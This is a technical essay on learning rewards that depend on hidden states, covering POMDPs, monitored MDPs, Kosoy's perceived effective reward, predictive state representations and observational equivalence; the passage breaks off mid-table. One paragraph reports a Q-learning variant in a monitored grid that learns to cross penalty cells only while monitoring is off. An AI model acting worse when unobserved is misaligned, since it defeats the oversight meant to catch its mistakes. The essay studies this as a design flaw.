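# Defining rewards over hidden states by what tests can show

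## Why can an agent fail to learn a reward that depends on a hidden state?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees this number after every action, but an agent can care about something it doesn't see. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Kosoy (2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually doesn't see the result when it happens, and she may never see it. Her reward depends on a hidden state of the world, and whether an agent can learn to earn such a reward depends on whether its actions could reveal that state.

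### Acting without seeing the state

In each round, the agent picks an action and receives an observation. The history is the sequence of past actions and observations, and a policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks the next action from the history. There is no last round, so theorists add up rewards using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, where a reward n rounds ahead is multiplied by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every round forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret γ as the chance in each round that the run continues.

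The standard model of an environment with hidden parts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of states, actions, observations, and the probabilities of each next state and each observation, given the current state and the chosen action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or, in some versions, to each combination of state and action. The agent receives only the observations.

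An agent that knows all these probabilities can still track where it probably is by maintaining a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history, and updating it by Bayes' rule after every round. Kaelbling's group gives the example of a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The goal has its own observation, and the other three cells look the same. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of one third on each of the three lookalike cells. It goes east and doesn't see the goal, so its belief over the four cells becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It goes east again and still doesn't see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, and it is now fairly sure that it is in the rightmost cell.

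Unlike a planner, which already has a model of the environment, a learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how the environment works and, in the Bayesian version, a prior probability for each. A learner is usually judged by its regret, which is the expected reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Bayesian regret is the average of this loss over the prior. Some regret is expected because learning takes time. The goal is for the regret per round (the total multiplied by 1 − γ) to approach zero as γ approaches 1, since a patient agent has a long future in which to make up for early mistakes. If no policy achieves this, the problem is unlearnable.

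### What the agent can find out about its reward

Much of the literature on POMDPs avoids hidden rewards by definition. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), for instance, defines the reward as a function of the observation, so an agent that receives the reward also sees it. Kosoy points out that such a perceived reward can be treated as a special case of a hidden one without loss of generality, because one can always write the reward into the observation.

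Other rewards are hidden, but the agent can investigate them. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner had been watching. A sensible robot should learn this by trying things when someone is there to judge them, and apply what it learned when no one is.

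How an algorithm handles missing rewards strongly affects what it learns. Parisi and colleagues tested several variants of Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, on a grid of nine cells with a goal worth 1 and penalty cells worth −10. The agent saw these rewards only with monitoring on, which reduced its total reward by 0.2 per step. One variant treated every missing reward as zero. It learned to cross the penalty cells with monitoring off and to turn monitoring on only where there was a positive reward to see. Another variant skipped its update whenever the reward was missing, and ended up asking for monitoring everywhere. The variant that worked kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each state and action, and used that average in place of missing rewards. It found the optimal policy here and in the two other versions of the grid. A proof supports this result, assuming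 that the agent can keep returning to every situation, the monitor never reports a false number, and every reward is visible under some circumstances.

Once the agent has learned such a reward, it may have no more reason to observe it. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a button turns monitoring on, at a penalty. The best policy is to leave the button alone, walk to the rightmost cell and collect a positive reward without observing it. But an agent that never pushed the button could not have learned this. Kosoy gives an example in which even the state is visible. A robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it runs an experiment.

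Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. If the monitor stays blank forever, Parisi and colleagues write, the problem is hopeless and no agent could ever learn an optimal policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) offers a fallback for problems where at least some rewards never show. In its example, RIGHT leads to a snake and UP leads to gold bars. LEFT leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent can never see which. The algorithm tries LEFT enough times to become confident that no reward will ever show, then assumes the worst and chooses the gold, even if LEFT does lead to the treasure. This is a reasonable way to act under ignorance, and it comes with a worst-case guarantee, but the agent still never learns where LEFT leads.

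### Two actions and one observation

In those monitored problems, the agent sees the state but doesn't know its reward, whereas in the first example in Kosoy's essay, the agent knows the reward of every state but can't tell which state it is in.

The environment has three states and two actions, a₊ and a₋. The starting state s₀ gives a reward of 1/2, the good state s₊ gives 1, and the bad state s₋ gives 0. The agent receives the same observation every round. It considers two hypotheses. Under T₊, action a₊ always leads to the good state and a₋ to the bad one. Under T₋, the effects are reversed. Under both hypotheses, each action has the same effect from every state, so no mistake is irreversible, because one correct action takes the agent out of the bad state.

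An informed agent presses the right button every time. It earns 1/2 at the start and 1 in every later round, which with γ = 0.9 comes to 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Here is what some other policies earn:

| Policy | Total if T₊ is true | Total if T₋ is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₊ | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Always a₋ | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Alternate, a₊ first | 5.24 | 4.76 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin each round | 5 | 5 | 5 |
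| Know the truth, press accordingly | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

With equal prior odds, every uninformed agent averages 5 in total, whatever its policy. For any round after the start, let p be the probability that the agent presses a₊ before that round. The observations are the same under both hypotheses, so p is too. The expected reward in that round is p if T₊ is true and 1 − p if T₋ is true, which averages to 1/2. The agent's Bayesian regret is therefore 4.5. Regret per round rises slightly with γ, from 0.45 at γ = 0.9 to 0.495 at γ = 0.99, and approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

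The hidden state alone does not explain the failure. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012), a survey of the field, discusses a problem with two states that also look identical. In each state, one of the two actions moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of r, while the other action leaves it in place and gives −r. The agent knows these rules but not where it starts. If it alternates between the two actions, it makes at most one mistake, in the first round. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward is at least 8, against 10 for an agent that sees everything. This agent doesn't need to see a reward either, but unlike the agent in Kosoy's example, it knows what each action does.

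Adding a third action, "look", is enough to make the two-button problem learnable. This action shows the agent the state without changing it. The agent presses a₊, looks, and from then on knows which button is the good one. Its expected total is 8.645, which is 0.855 less than the informed agent's, compared with a gap of 4.5 without "look". The total loss stays below 1 however patient the agent is, so the average loss per step becomes negligible over a long future.

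Learning is impossible in Kosoy's example, but the example is not strictly "hopeless" in the sense of the monitored problems. The definition in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) requires every policy to be optimal for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out. Kosoy's example has only two hypotheses, and a policy that mixes the buttons is optimal under neither.

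### Paying the agent by its expectations

A standard way to remove hidden rewards works well for planning. It replaces the reward of the true state with the expected reward under the agent's belief, which is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the probability the agent assigns to that state. If the rightmost cell of the corridor had a reward of 1 and the others had 0, the agent would receive 0.74 after its second step east. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks strange, since the agent seems to be rewarded for "merely believing that it is in good states". They respond that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so the beliefs are the true probabilities of the states and the substitute is the true expected reward.

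A learner has no correct model, but it does have a prior, and it can average over its hypotheses as well as over the states. Kosoy calls the result the perceived effective reward. After a history h it is

ER(h) = E[R(s) | h],

where s is the current state and the expectation runs over everything the agent is unsure of. ER is a function of the history alone, so the agent can always compute it, and formally the reward has become a perceived one.

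Replacing the true reward with ER preserves expected utility. A policy's choices depend only on the history, so the expected reward given a history is the same whichever policy produced it. The average of ER over a policy's possible histories therefore equals the average true reward in each round, and the discounted sums are equal too. In the two-button example with equal odds, no history changes the agent's belief, so ER is always 1/2 and every policy totals 5. This matches the average column of the table, except for the last row, which describes an agent that isn't learning anything.

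Replacing the true reward with ER changes the regret. The two totals agree only after averaging over the hypotheses, but the informed agent chooses its policy for each hypothesis before any averaging. It gets 9.5 under the true reward and 5 under ER, the same as every other agent, because ER is 1/2 whatever it presses. The regret therefore drops from 4.5 to 0, even though the uninformed agent has learned nothing.

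With uneven odds, the substitute reward can lead to slightly absurd behavior. Let the prior probability of T₊ be 0.7, so that ER is 0.7 after a press of a₊ and 0.3 after a press of a₋. If T₋ is true, the informed agent knows for certain that a₊ leads to the bad state, but it still presses a₊ every round because the substitute reward is higher for a₊. Kosoy describes the reference agent as knowing how the environment behaves but having to pretend that it doesn't when it computes its reward.

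Does this matter? If all one wants is a decision about which button to press, I don't think... 

so, a Bayesian might answer, and for that purpose the Bayesian is right. ER ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, and nobody can beat 5 in the two-button problem anyway. But with ER as the reward, a problem that no agent can learn has the same regret, zero, as a problem that the agent has already mastered. Anyone who wants to know whether learning is possible has to work with the hidden reward itself. Kosoy adds a practical worry: ER is usually a more complicated function than the reward it replaces, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to handle it.

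### States as labels

The problem in the two-button example comes from how the states are named. Swapping the names of the good and bad states in hypothesis T₊ gives T₋, in which a₊ leads to s₋ and a₋ leads to s₊. The two hypotheses therefore describe the same machine, and the names affect only the reward function, not how the machine behaves towards the agent.

Kosoy's diagnosis is roughly that the states s₊ and s₋ carry different rewards, but no experiment can tell them apart because they are just abstract labels in a model. Alice is in a much better position because the people she wants to help exist, and somebody can measure how they are doing, even if she never does. She would be in the agent's position if she cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition made no difference to anything in the world.

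To fix this, Kosoy proposes attaching rewards to states defined by the observable consequences of the agent's actions, rather than to labels. This requires describing a hidden state using only actions and observations, as a predictive state does.

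## How can a hidden state be described by the outcomes of tests?

An agent that can't see a machine's state can still list how the machine would respond to each sequence of actions. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) proposed using this list as the state itself. They call their model a predictive state representation, or PSR, and present it as the first specific version of the idea to include both chance and actions. Its states don't have the kind of labels that caused the trouble in the two-button problem.

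### Tests and their predictions

A test is a possible future sequence of actions and observations, for example "press the button, see a light, press again, see nothing". Its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations, in that order, if the agent takes those actions. After a history h, the prediction of a test t is

p(t | h) = p(ht) / p(h),

where ht is the history followed by the test, and p(h) is the probability of the observations in h given its actions. The agent's policy doesn't affect this number because the test already fixes the actions.

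The predictive state after h consists of the predictions for all tests, most of which the agent will never run. Running one test usually changes the state, so the agent can't then run the others from the same starting point. It can still have a correct prediction for each of two tests that it couldn't run together.

The two-bit box, an invented machine, is a small example of this. It contains two hidden bits, x and y, and has four controls:

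- Button X shows x, then redraws both bits at random.
- Button Y shows y, then redraws both bits at random.
- Lever A shows nothing and redraws the bits as equal (00 or 11, with probability 1/2 each).
- Lever B shows nothing and redraws the bits as unequal (01 or 10, with probability 1/2 each).

Anyone who reads one bit loses the other. There are four hidden states, and for each test one can write down the probability that it succeeds from each of them. Littman and colleagues call this list the outcome vector of the test. Three of them are enough for the box:

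| Hidden state (x, y) | X shows 1 | Y shows 1 | A shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pulling lever A always shows nothing, so the last column can't distinguish the states on its own, but it makes other tests easy to express. For instance, the outcome vector of "X shows 0" is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the last column minus the first.

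Longer tests give no further information about the hidden state. The first action redraws the bits independently of their old values, so the rest of the test has the same probability from every starting state. For example, "X shows 1, then Y shows 1" has the outcome vector (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), which is half of the first column. Every test in the box therefore has an outcome vector that is a weighted sum of the three columns. The columns are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the other two, so the box has rank 3 although it has four hidden states.

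None of the tests shows whether the bits are equal. A test that did would have the outcome vector (1, 0, 0, 1), which no weighted sum of the three columns produces. Suppose an agent receives the box with a belief of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the four states, in the order of the table. It predicts that X shows 1 with probability 0.7 and that Y shows 1 with probability 0.6. A belief of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gives the same predictions, although the probability of equal bits is 0.7 instead of 0.5.

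### The table of histories and tests

The outcome vectors of the box come from a model with hidden states. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, showed how to derive a PSR without such a model. They imagine an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test, where each entry is the prediction p(t | h). They regard this table, the system-dynamics matrix, as the system itself, and any POMDP or PSR as just a way to generate it. The row for the empty history determines all the others, because p(t | h) is p(ht) divided by p(h), and both are entries in that row.

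An example from Littman and colleagues, the float/reset problem, shows what such a table looks like. Five states stand in a line, and the system starts at the right end. The action "float" moves it one place left or right with equal probability, and a move past either end leaves it where it is. The action "reset" jumps to the right end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset from the right end shows 1. Here is a corner of the table:

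| History | Reset shows 1 | Float, then reset shows 1 | Float twice, then reset shows 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Float | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Float twice | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Float three times | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The predictions keep falling towards 0.2 as the number of floats grows, so the table has infinitely many different rows. No model that remembers only the last few steps can reproduce it exactly. But the rank of the table, the largest number of linearly independent columns, is only 5. Singh and colleagues call this rank the system's linear dimension.

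The table's rank can't exceed the number of hidden states in any POMDP that describes the system. After a history h, the prediction of a test is the average of its predictions from each hidden state, weighted by the belief state b(h). With k hidden states, each row of the table is therefore a weighted average of the k rows one would get by starting from each hidden state with certainty, so the rows span at most k dimensions. In matrix form, the table is the product of a matrix with k columns, which holds the beliefs, and a matrix with k rows, which holds the outcome vectors of all tests.

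The table's rank can be lower than the rank of the outcome vectors. In the two-bit box, any action leaves each bit, taken alone, equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all rows after the first are identical and the table has rank 2 at most. The outcome vectors have rank 3 because they cover every hidden state, including states the agent cannot bring about with certainty. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, define the PSR rank by the outcome vectors, so it is 3 for the box and does not depend on how the system starts.

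### Core tests and the update rule

A core set is a largest possible set of linearly independent tests, and a PSR stores the predictions of these core tests only. There are many ways to choose them, but every core set of a system has the same size. The outcome matrix U has a row for each hidden state and a column for each core test, so the table above is the matrix U of the two-bit box. If a POMDP is available, the stored vector is

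p(h) = b(h)U.

For the belief 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, this gives (0.7, 0.6, 1).

The prediction of any other test follows from these numbers. Its outcome vector u(t) is a weighted sum of the columns of U. Averaging over a belief preserves weighted sums, so the same weights work after every history:

p(t | h) = p(h) · m(t), with m(t) = U⁺u(t).

Here m(t) is the list of weights, and U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U, which recovers the weights from the outcome vector. For "Y shows 0" in the box, the weights are (0, −1, 1), so the prediction is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

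After the agent takes action a and sees observation o, it has to update the stored vector. The new prediction of a core test q is the probability of seeing o and then passing q, divided by the probability of seeing o:

p(q | hao) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h).

Both the numerator and the denominator are predictions of tests from the old history, so the agent can compute them with the linear rule and never needs to refer to a hidden state. Suppose it presses X in the box and sees 1. The numerators for the three core tests are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.7, and the denominator is 0.7. Dividing gives the new vector (0.5, 0.5, 1).

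The update is more complicated in the float/reset problem. The five tests in one core set are whether a reset shows 1 after zero, one, two, three or four floats. At the start, the predictions are (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375). After a float, each prediction moves one place to the left, because its test now needs one fewer float. Only the last prediction has to be calculated. Singh and colleagues give the weights on the five old predictions as 0.0625, −0.0625, −0.75, 0.75 and 1, which yields 0.3125 here. A reset restores the original vector.

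Some of these weights are negative, but a POMDP's transition and observation probabilities can't be. According to Singh and colleagues, this is the main reason linear PSRs can describe more systems than finite POMDPs can.

Rank 5 is the minimum only for linear rules. In the float/reset problem, the first two predictions determine how many floats there have been since the last reset, so two numbers are enough in principle. But the update is then nonlinear and amounts to finding the current pair in an infinite series and reading off the next one. Littman and colleagues restrict their main theorem to the linear case, where they can guarantee that a PSR needs no more core tests than the smallest POMDP has states.

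### Finding the core tests

The proof of this theorem includes a search that finds a core set for any finite POMDP. The search starts from the empty test, whose outcome vector is all ones, and extends it by putting one action and one observation in front. If the new test's outcome vector is not a weighted sum of those collected so far, the search keeps the test and extends it in the same way. It stops when no extension of the empty test or of a kept test meets this condition.

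The new step goes in front because the outcome vector of the longer test then follows directly from that of the shorter one. From a hidden state s,

u(aot)(s) = Σ P(s′, o | s, a) · u(t)(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This formula is linear in u(t), which is why the search can safely stop. If u(t) is a weighted sum of core vectors, then u(aot) is the same weighted sum of one-step extensions of core tests. All of those extensions are themselves weighted sums of core vectors, or the search would have kept going. By induction, no test of any length can fall outside the set. With n hidden states, the search keeps at most n tests, since outcome vectors have only n entries. Every test it keeps is one step longer than the test it came from, so none has more than n steps, and the whole search takes polynomial time.

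The original search is depth-first, so it can choose longer tests than necessary. In the two-bit box, if it tries button X first and observation 0 before 1, it keeps "X shows 0", "X shows 1, X shows 0", and then "Y shows 0, X shows 1, X shows 0". Baisero and Amato use a breadth-first variant, which tries shorter tests before longer ones. In the box, it would select "X shows 0", "X shows 1" and "Y shows 0". These two core sets and the one in the table give different numbers but contain the same information.

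Baisero and Amato apply their variant to a corridor of five cells, where an agent may or may not be carrying a load. The agent can observe whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between, but not whether it is carrying the load. The POMDP has ten states, two for each cell, and the search finds five core tests, none longer than two steps.

This procedure is of limited help to an agent in an unknown environment, because computing outcome vectors requires the hidden-state model that the PSR was supposed to replace. Littman and colleagues hoped that PSRs would be easier to learn from data than POMDPs, because PSR states refer to things the agent can observe, but they acknowledged in their paper that this was speculation.

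### Other definitions of state by prediction

Littman and colleagues took the word "test" from work on deterministic machines. In Rivest and Schapire's *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994), a test is a sequence of actions followed by a yes-or-no observation, and it either succeeds or fails. The set of tests that succeed in a state identifies that state, as long as every pair of states differs on at least one test. Two tests are equivalent if they give the same result in every state. The machine's diversity is the number of groups of equivalent tests.

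Diversity can be much smaller than the number of states. Rivest and Schapire describe a robot that sees the leftmost bit of a register and can flip that bit or rotate the register in either direction. With 10 bits, there are 1,024 states but only 20 groups of tests, two for each bit (one for its value and one for the opposite value). The same approach let them infer the structure of an automaton based on Rubik's Cube, with about 10¹⁹ states, in about two minutes on a computer of the time.

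A linear PSR loses this advantage on the register. Singh and colleagues report that it needs as many core tests as there are states, while a nonlinear PSR needs only one more than the number of bits. The linear PSR needs more because, when the agent is unsure of the bits, the probability that two of them are both 1 doesn't follow from the probability of each. In a two-bit register, the robot can test whether both are 1 by reading one bit, rotating, and reading the other, so the rank is 4. In the two-bit box, reading one bit destroys the other, and the rank is 3.

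*Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (Jaeger, 2000) describes random processes that involve no actions. It represents the state as a function that gives the probability of every possible continuation. Each observation has its own operator, which turns the current function into the next one, up to a scaling factor. These operators are linear, even when the process looks nothing like a linear system.

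Jaeger's "probability clock" has three dimensions, but no finite hidden Markov model (in effect a POMDP without actions) can describe it. The process produces the letters a and b. Every b resets it, and every a rotates its state vector by one radian, so during a run of a's the probability of another a rises and falls about once every six steps. One radian is not a rational fraction of a full circle, so the rotation never returns to exactly the same angle, and a finite set of hidden states can't produce this behavior. A small predictive state can therefore describe some systems that have no finite hidden-state model.

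Jaeger also gives a method for learning such models. It counts how often certain sequences follow one another in a long record, and recovers the operators by inverting a matrix of counts. Littman and colleagues point out that this gets harder once there are actions, because the record then also depends on how the agent behaved. Jaeger later extended the models to include actions, but Singh and colleagues point out that, in the form his learning method can handle, all the tests that make up the state have to share one sequence of actions. They construct a system with four hidden states in which one action fails to separate one pair of states and the other action fails to separate another pair, so no single sequence is enough. The two-bit box shows the same limitation, because any sequence that starts with button X reveals nothing about the present value of y.

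Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of the physics of complex systems, groups histories into causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all futures, a definition that *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* traces to Crutchfield and Young (1989). *Computational Mechanics* describes a step-by-step method that first groups histories with the same distribution for the next observation, then splits the groups by their distributions for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies the definition to one-dimensional spin lattices, which are simple models of magnets.

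Causal states are separate classes, and their definition does not depend on whether one class's predictions are a mixture of other classes' predictions. Grouping the histories of the float/reset problem this way would give infinitely many classes, because every additional float changes the predictions. The PSR needs only five core tests because it also uses the linear relations between those predictions. These relations also matter for rewards, because the expected reward of a gamble is a weighted average.

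### The space of all predictive states

A PSR describes one system. Kosoy instead fixes only the sets of actions and observations, and constructs the space of all predictive states that any environment could have. She calls the points in this space instrumental states.

The construction starts with futures of length zero, where there is nothing to predict, so the space IS₀ is a single point. A state in IS₁ contains, for each action, a probability distribution over the next observation. A state in IS₂ contains these distributions too, along with a state in IS₁ for each action and each observation that could follow it, which describes what comes next. In general, a state in ISₙ₊₁ consists of an observation distribution for each action and a state in ISₙ for each action and possible observation.

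Kosoy stores each next state multiplied by the probability of reaching it, together with that probability. This format handles mixtures of states correctly. Suppose a fair coin, whose result the agent doesn't see, decides whether the agent faces state θ or state θ′. For some action, θ gives observation 1 with probability 0.8 and then leads to v, while θ′ gives it with probability 0.2 and then leads to v′. If the agent sees observation 1, θ is four times as likely as θ′, so the next state should be 0.8v + 0.2v′. Averaging v and v′ equally would ignore this evidence. In Kosoy's format, the two entries are (0.8v, 0.8) and (0.2v′, 0.2). Their average is (0.4v + 0.1v′, 0.5), and dividing the first part by the second gives 0.8v + 0.2v′, as Bayes' rule requires.

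The space is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of any two of its points. The main constraint on a state is that for each action the observation probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, and averaging two states preserves this. Kosoy proves that, under any policy, a mixture produces the same distribution of histories as choosing one of the two states at random with the corresponding probabilities. She also proves that two points of the space are the same if no policy can tell them apart.

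For any finite length, the space of predictive states is a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, but it is usually not a simplex. A simplex is a shape, such as a triangle or tetrahedron, in which every point is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way. The set of all probability distributions over a finite list is a simplex, and so is the set of belief states of a POMDP. If the space of predictive states were a simplex, each predictive state would correspond to exactly one probability distribution over its corners.

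Kosoy's counterexample has two actions, two observations and one step. A state is a pair of probabilities, those of observation 1 under each action. The two probabilities can vary independently, so IS₁ is a square. Its center, where both are 1/2, is an equal mixture of the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and also an equal mixture of (0, 1) and (1, 0). No experiment can distinguish these mixtures, because the agent can try only one action.

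The possible predictions for the two-bit box form this square. The four hidden states are its corners, with the prediction for button X on one axis and the prediction for button Y on the other. There are no other axes because the levers always show nothing and longer tests add no information. The belief states form a tetrahedron with the same four hidden states at its corners, and multiplying by U flattens it into the square. Equal bits correspond to one diagonal and unequal bits to the other, and the diagonals cross in the center.

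With only one action, every test of a given length is a possible outcome of the same experiment. A predictive state is then an ordinary probability distribution over sequences of observations, and ISₙ is a simplex. With more actions, ISₙ has to cover mutually exclusive choices of action, and its dimension grows quickly. For two actions and two observations, it has 2 dimensions for one step, 10 for two steps and 42 for three.

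To cover futures of unlimited length, Kosoy takes a sequence of states, one from each ISₙ, in which each state is the next one with its last step removed. The space of these sequences is ISω. Each point in ISω specifies the probability of every observation after every possible history, so it completely describes a stochastic environment. An environment's predictive state is therefore the same object as the environment from now on.

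Every hidden state of a finite POMDP corresponds to exactly one point of ISω, found by computing the probabilities of all tests from that state, as in a row of the outcome table. Different hidden states can correspond to the same point. In the two-button problem, the agent gets the same observation whatever it does, so ISω is a single point, and the good, bad and starting states all correspond to it.

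## When can no policy tell two histories apart?

Suppose an agent pulls lever A on the two-bit box. It sees nothing, but it knows the bits are now equal, so its belief is 1/2 on 00 and 1/2 on 11. If it had pulled lever B instead, it would also have seen nothing, and its belief would be 1/2 on 01 and 1/2 on 10. These two beliefs have no hidden state in common. Yet multiplying either by the outcome matrix U gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), so every test has the same prediction after lever A as after lever B.

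Two histories are observationally equivalent if every policy, followed from then on, produces the same distribution of future observations after both. The policy may use only what happens after the history ends. Otherwise, an agent that remembers which lever it pulled could press X after lever A and Y after lever B, and any difference in what it saw would come from its own choices and give it no new information about the box. If the two histories are equivalent, a stranger who didn't see the lever move could operate the box in any way, for any length of time, without getting any evidence about which lever it was.

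### From tests to policies

A policy can react to what it sees and can choose at random, whereas a test fixes its actions in advance. It isn't obvious that checking tests is enough to cover all policies, but the proof is short. Take a possible future a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ and call it t. After a history h, a policy π produces this future with probability

π(a₁) · p(a₁o₁ | h) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · p(a₂o₂ | ha₁o₁) · …

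Every round contributes one factor from the policy and one from the environment. The policy's factors don't depend on h, because the policy sees only what happens after h. By the definition of a prediction, the environment's factors multiply to p(t | h). Writing π(t) for the product of the policy's factors gives

P(t | h, π) = π(t) · p(t | h).

For example, suppose the stranger presses X with probability 1/3 and Y otherwise, and always presses Y next if X shows 1. The future "X shows 1, then Y shows 0" has π(t) = 1/3 and a prediction of 1/4, so it happens with probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, whichever lever the agent pulled.

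If every test has the same prediction after h and h′, the formula gives every finite future the same probability after both, under every policy. The probabilities of finite futures determine the distribution over infinite ones, so that distribution is also the same. For the converse, suppose some test t has a prediction of 0.3 after h and 0.4 after h′. A policy that takes the test's actions in order, regardless of the observations, has π(t) = 1, so t occurs with probability 0.3 after h and 0.4 after h′. Two histories are therefore observationally equivalent exactly when they have the same predictive state.

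If two histories can be told apart, some fixed sequence of actions has a chance of doing so, but reacting to observations can still make the experiment more efficient. Suppose a machine's first signal shows which of two buttons will reveal a hidden bit, and pressing the other button destroys the bit. A policy that reads the signal never presses the wrong button, while a fixed sequence may.

Kosoy proves the corresponding result for her space of predictive states by induction on the length of the future, using only deterministic policies. She picks a first action and compares the probability of each first observation. She then compares the states that follow, whose futures are one step shorter, using an arbitrary deterministic policy for the remaining steps. The result for futures of unlimited length follows. The product formula gives a slightly stronger result, since it needs only policies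 that ignore their observations.

Her result about mixtures implies that, for the box, the distribution of futures under any policy is the average of the distributions from 00 and 11 after lever A, and the average of those from 01 and 10 after lever B. Both averages lie at the center of the square of predictions.

Equivalent histories also stay equivalent whatever happens next, because the update rule computes the new predictions from the old ones alone, and those are the same for h and h′. The agent is therefore worse off than in ordinary ignorance, where decisive evidence may still turn up later.

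### How long the tests have to be

For a POMDP with n hidden states, tests of at most n − 1 steps are enough to determine whether any policy can tell two histories apart, even though there are infinitely many tests.

To see why, let Vₘ be the set of all weighted sums of outcome vectors of tests with at most m steps. V₀ contains only multiples of the empty test's outcome vector, which is all ones, so its dimension is 1. As in the search for core tests, adding a step to the front of a test changes its outcome vector linearly, so Vₘ determines Vₘ₊₁. Once the sets stop growing, they therefore never grow again. Until then, the dimension rises by at least 1 each time m increases by 1. It starts at 1 and can't exceed n, so it can rise at most n − 1 times.

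Every outcome vector is thus a weighted sum of outcome vectors of tests with at most n − 1 steps. If two beliefs give the same predictions for these tests, they do so for all tests. The same argument with the rank r in place of n shows that r − 1 steps are enough. In the two-bit box, the dimensions are 1, 3, 3 and so on, so one-step tests are enough.

Some machines do need all n − 1 steps. Consider a countdown timer with n states and one button. In state 1, it beeps at every press. In any other state k, a press is silent and moves the timer to state k − 1. The first beep from state k comes at press k, so states n and n − 1 first differ at press n − 1.

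The bound also applies to histories from two different machines, with n₁ and n₂ hidden states. Together the machines can be treated as one machine with n₁ + n₂ states, in which no action leads from one part to the other, so n₁ + n₂ − 1 steps are enough. A learner needs this version because its hypotheses are different machines.

In practice, nobody has to go through the tests one by one. With 10 hidden states, two actions and two observations, there are 262,144 tests of nine steps, but U has at most 10 columns. Two beliefs b and b′ are equivalent exactly when

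(b − b′)U = 0.

In the box, the only differences that satisfy this equation are multiples of (1, −1, −1, 1). The beliefs after the two levers differ by half of this vector. The beliefs (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5), which also gave identical predictions, differ by a tenth of it.

Any difference in predictions, however small, breaks observational equivalence. If two histories differ only in that one test has a prediction of 0.50 after the first and 0.51 after the second, it would take on the order of ten thousand runs to notice, and an agent can rarely return to the same history that often. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also uses a graded version, which calls two histories γ-distinguishable if some test has predictions that differ by at least γ. This is closer to what an agent could find out in practice, but it doesn't sort histories into classes. With γ =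 0.1, predictions of 0.50 and 0.56 are too close to distinguish, and so are 0.56 and 0.62, but 0.50 and 0.62 can be distinguished.

### Equal now, or equal under one policy

Two histories can end in the same observation and agree on every one-step test without being equivalent. In Littman and colleagues' float/reset problem, the agent has just seen a 0 whether it has floated once or twice. The next observation also has the same distribution after both histories, since another float always shows 0 and a reset shows 1 with probability 0.5. But if the agent floats and then resets, the probability that the reset shows 1 is 0.5 after one float and 0.375 after two.

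Another shortcut is to compare histories only under the policy the agent follows. This changes the prediction problem, as Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) explain in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. They distinguish three such problems. A model of the environment predicts observations for any future actions, and its equivalence relation is the one defined above. A model of the agent predicts actions for any future observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when this agent runs in this environment.

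Their example has one hidden bit and two actions. "Reset" redraws the bit at random, and "hold" leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit, which is wrong with some fixed probability, say 0.1. A simple controller operates this machine. It resets, then holds once. If the hold shows 1, it holds a second time before it resets again; if the hold shows 0, it resets immediately. Three histories, each starting with a reset, are enough to show how the relations differ:

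| History | Belief that the bit is 1 | Controller's next action |
|---|---|---|
| Reset shows 1, hold shows 0 | 0.5 | Reset |
| Reset shows 0, hold shows 1 | 0.5 | Hold |
| Reset shows 0, hold shows 0 | 0.012 | Reset |

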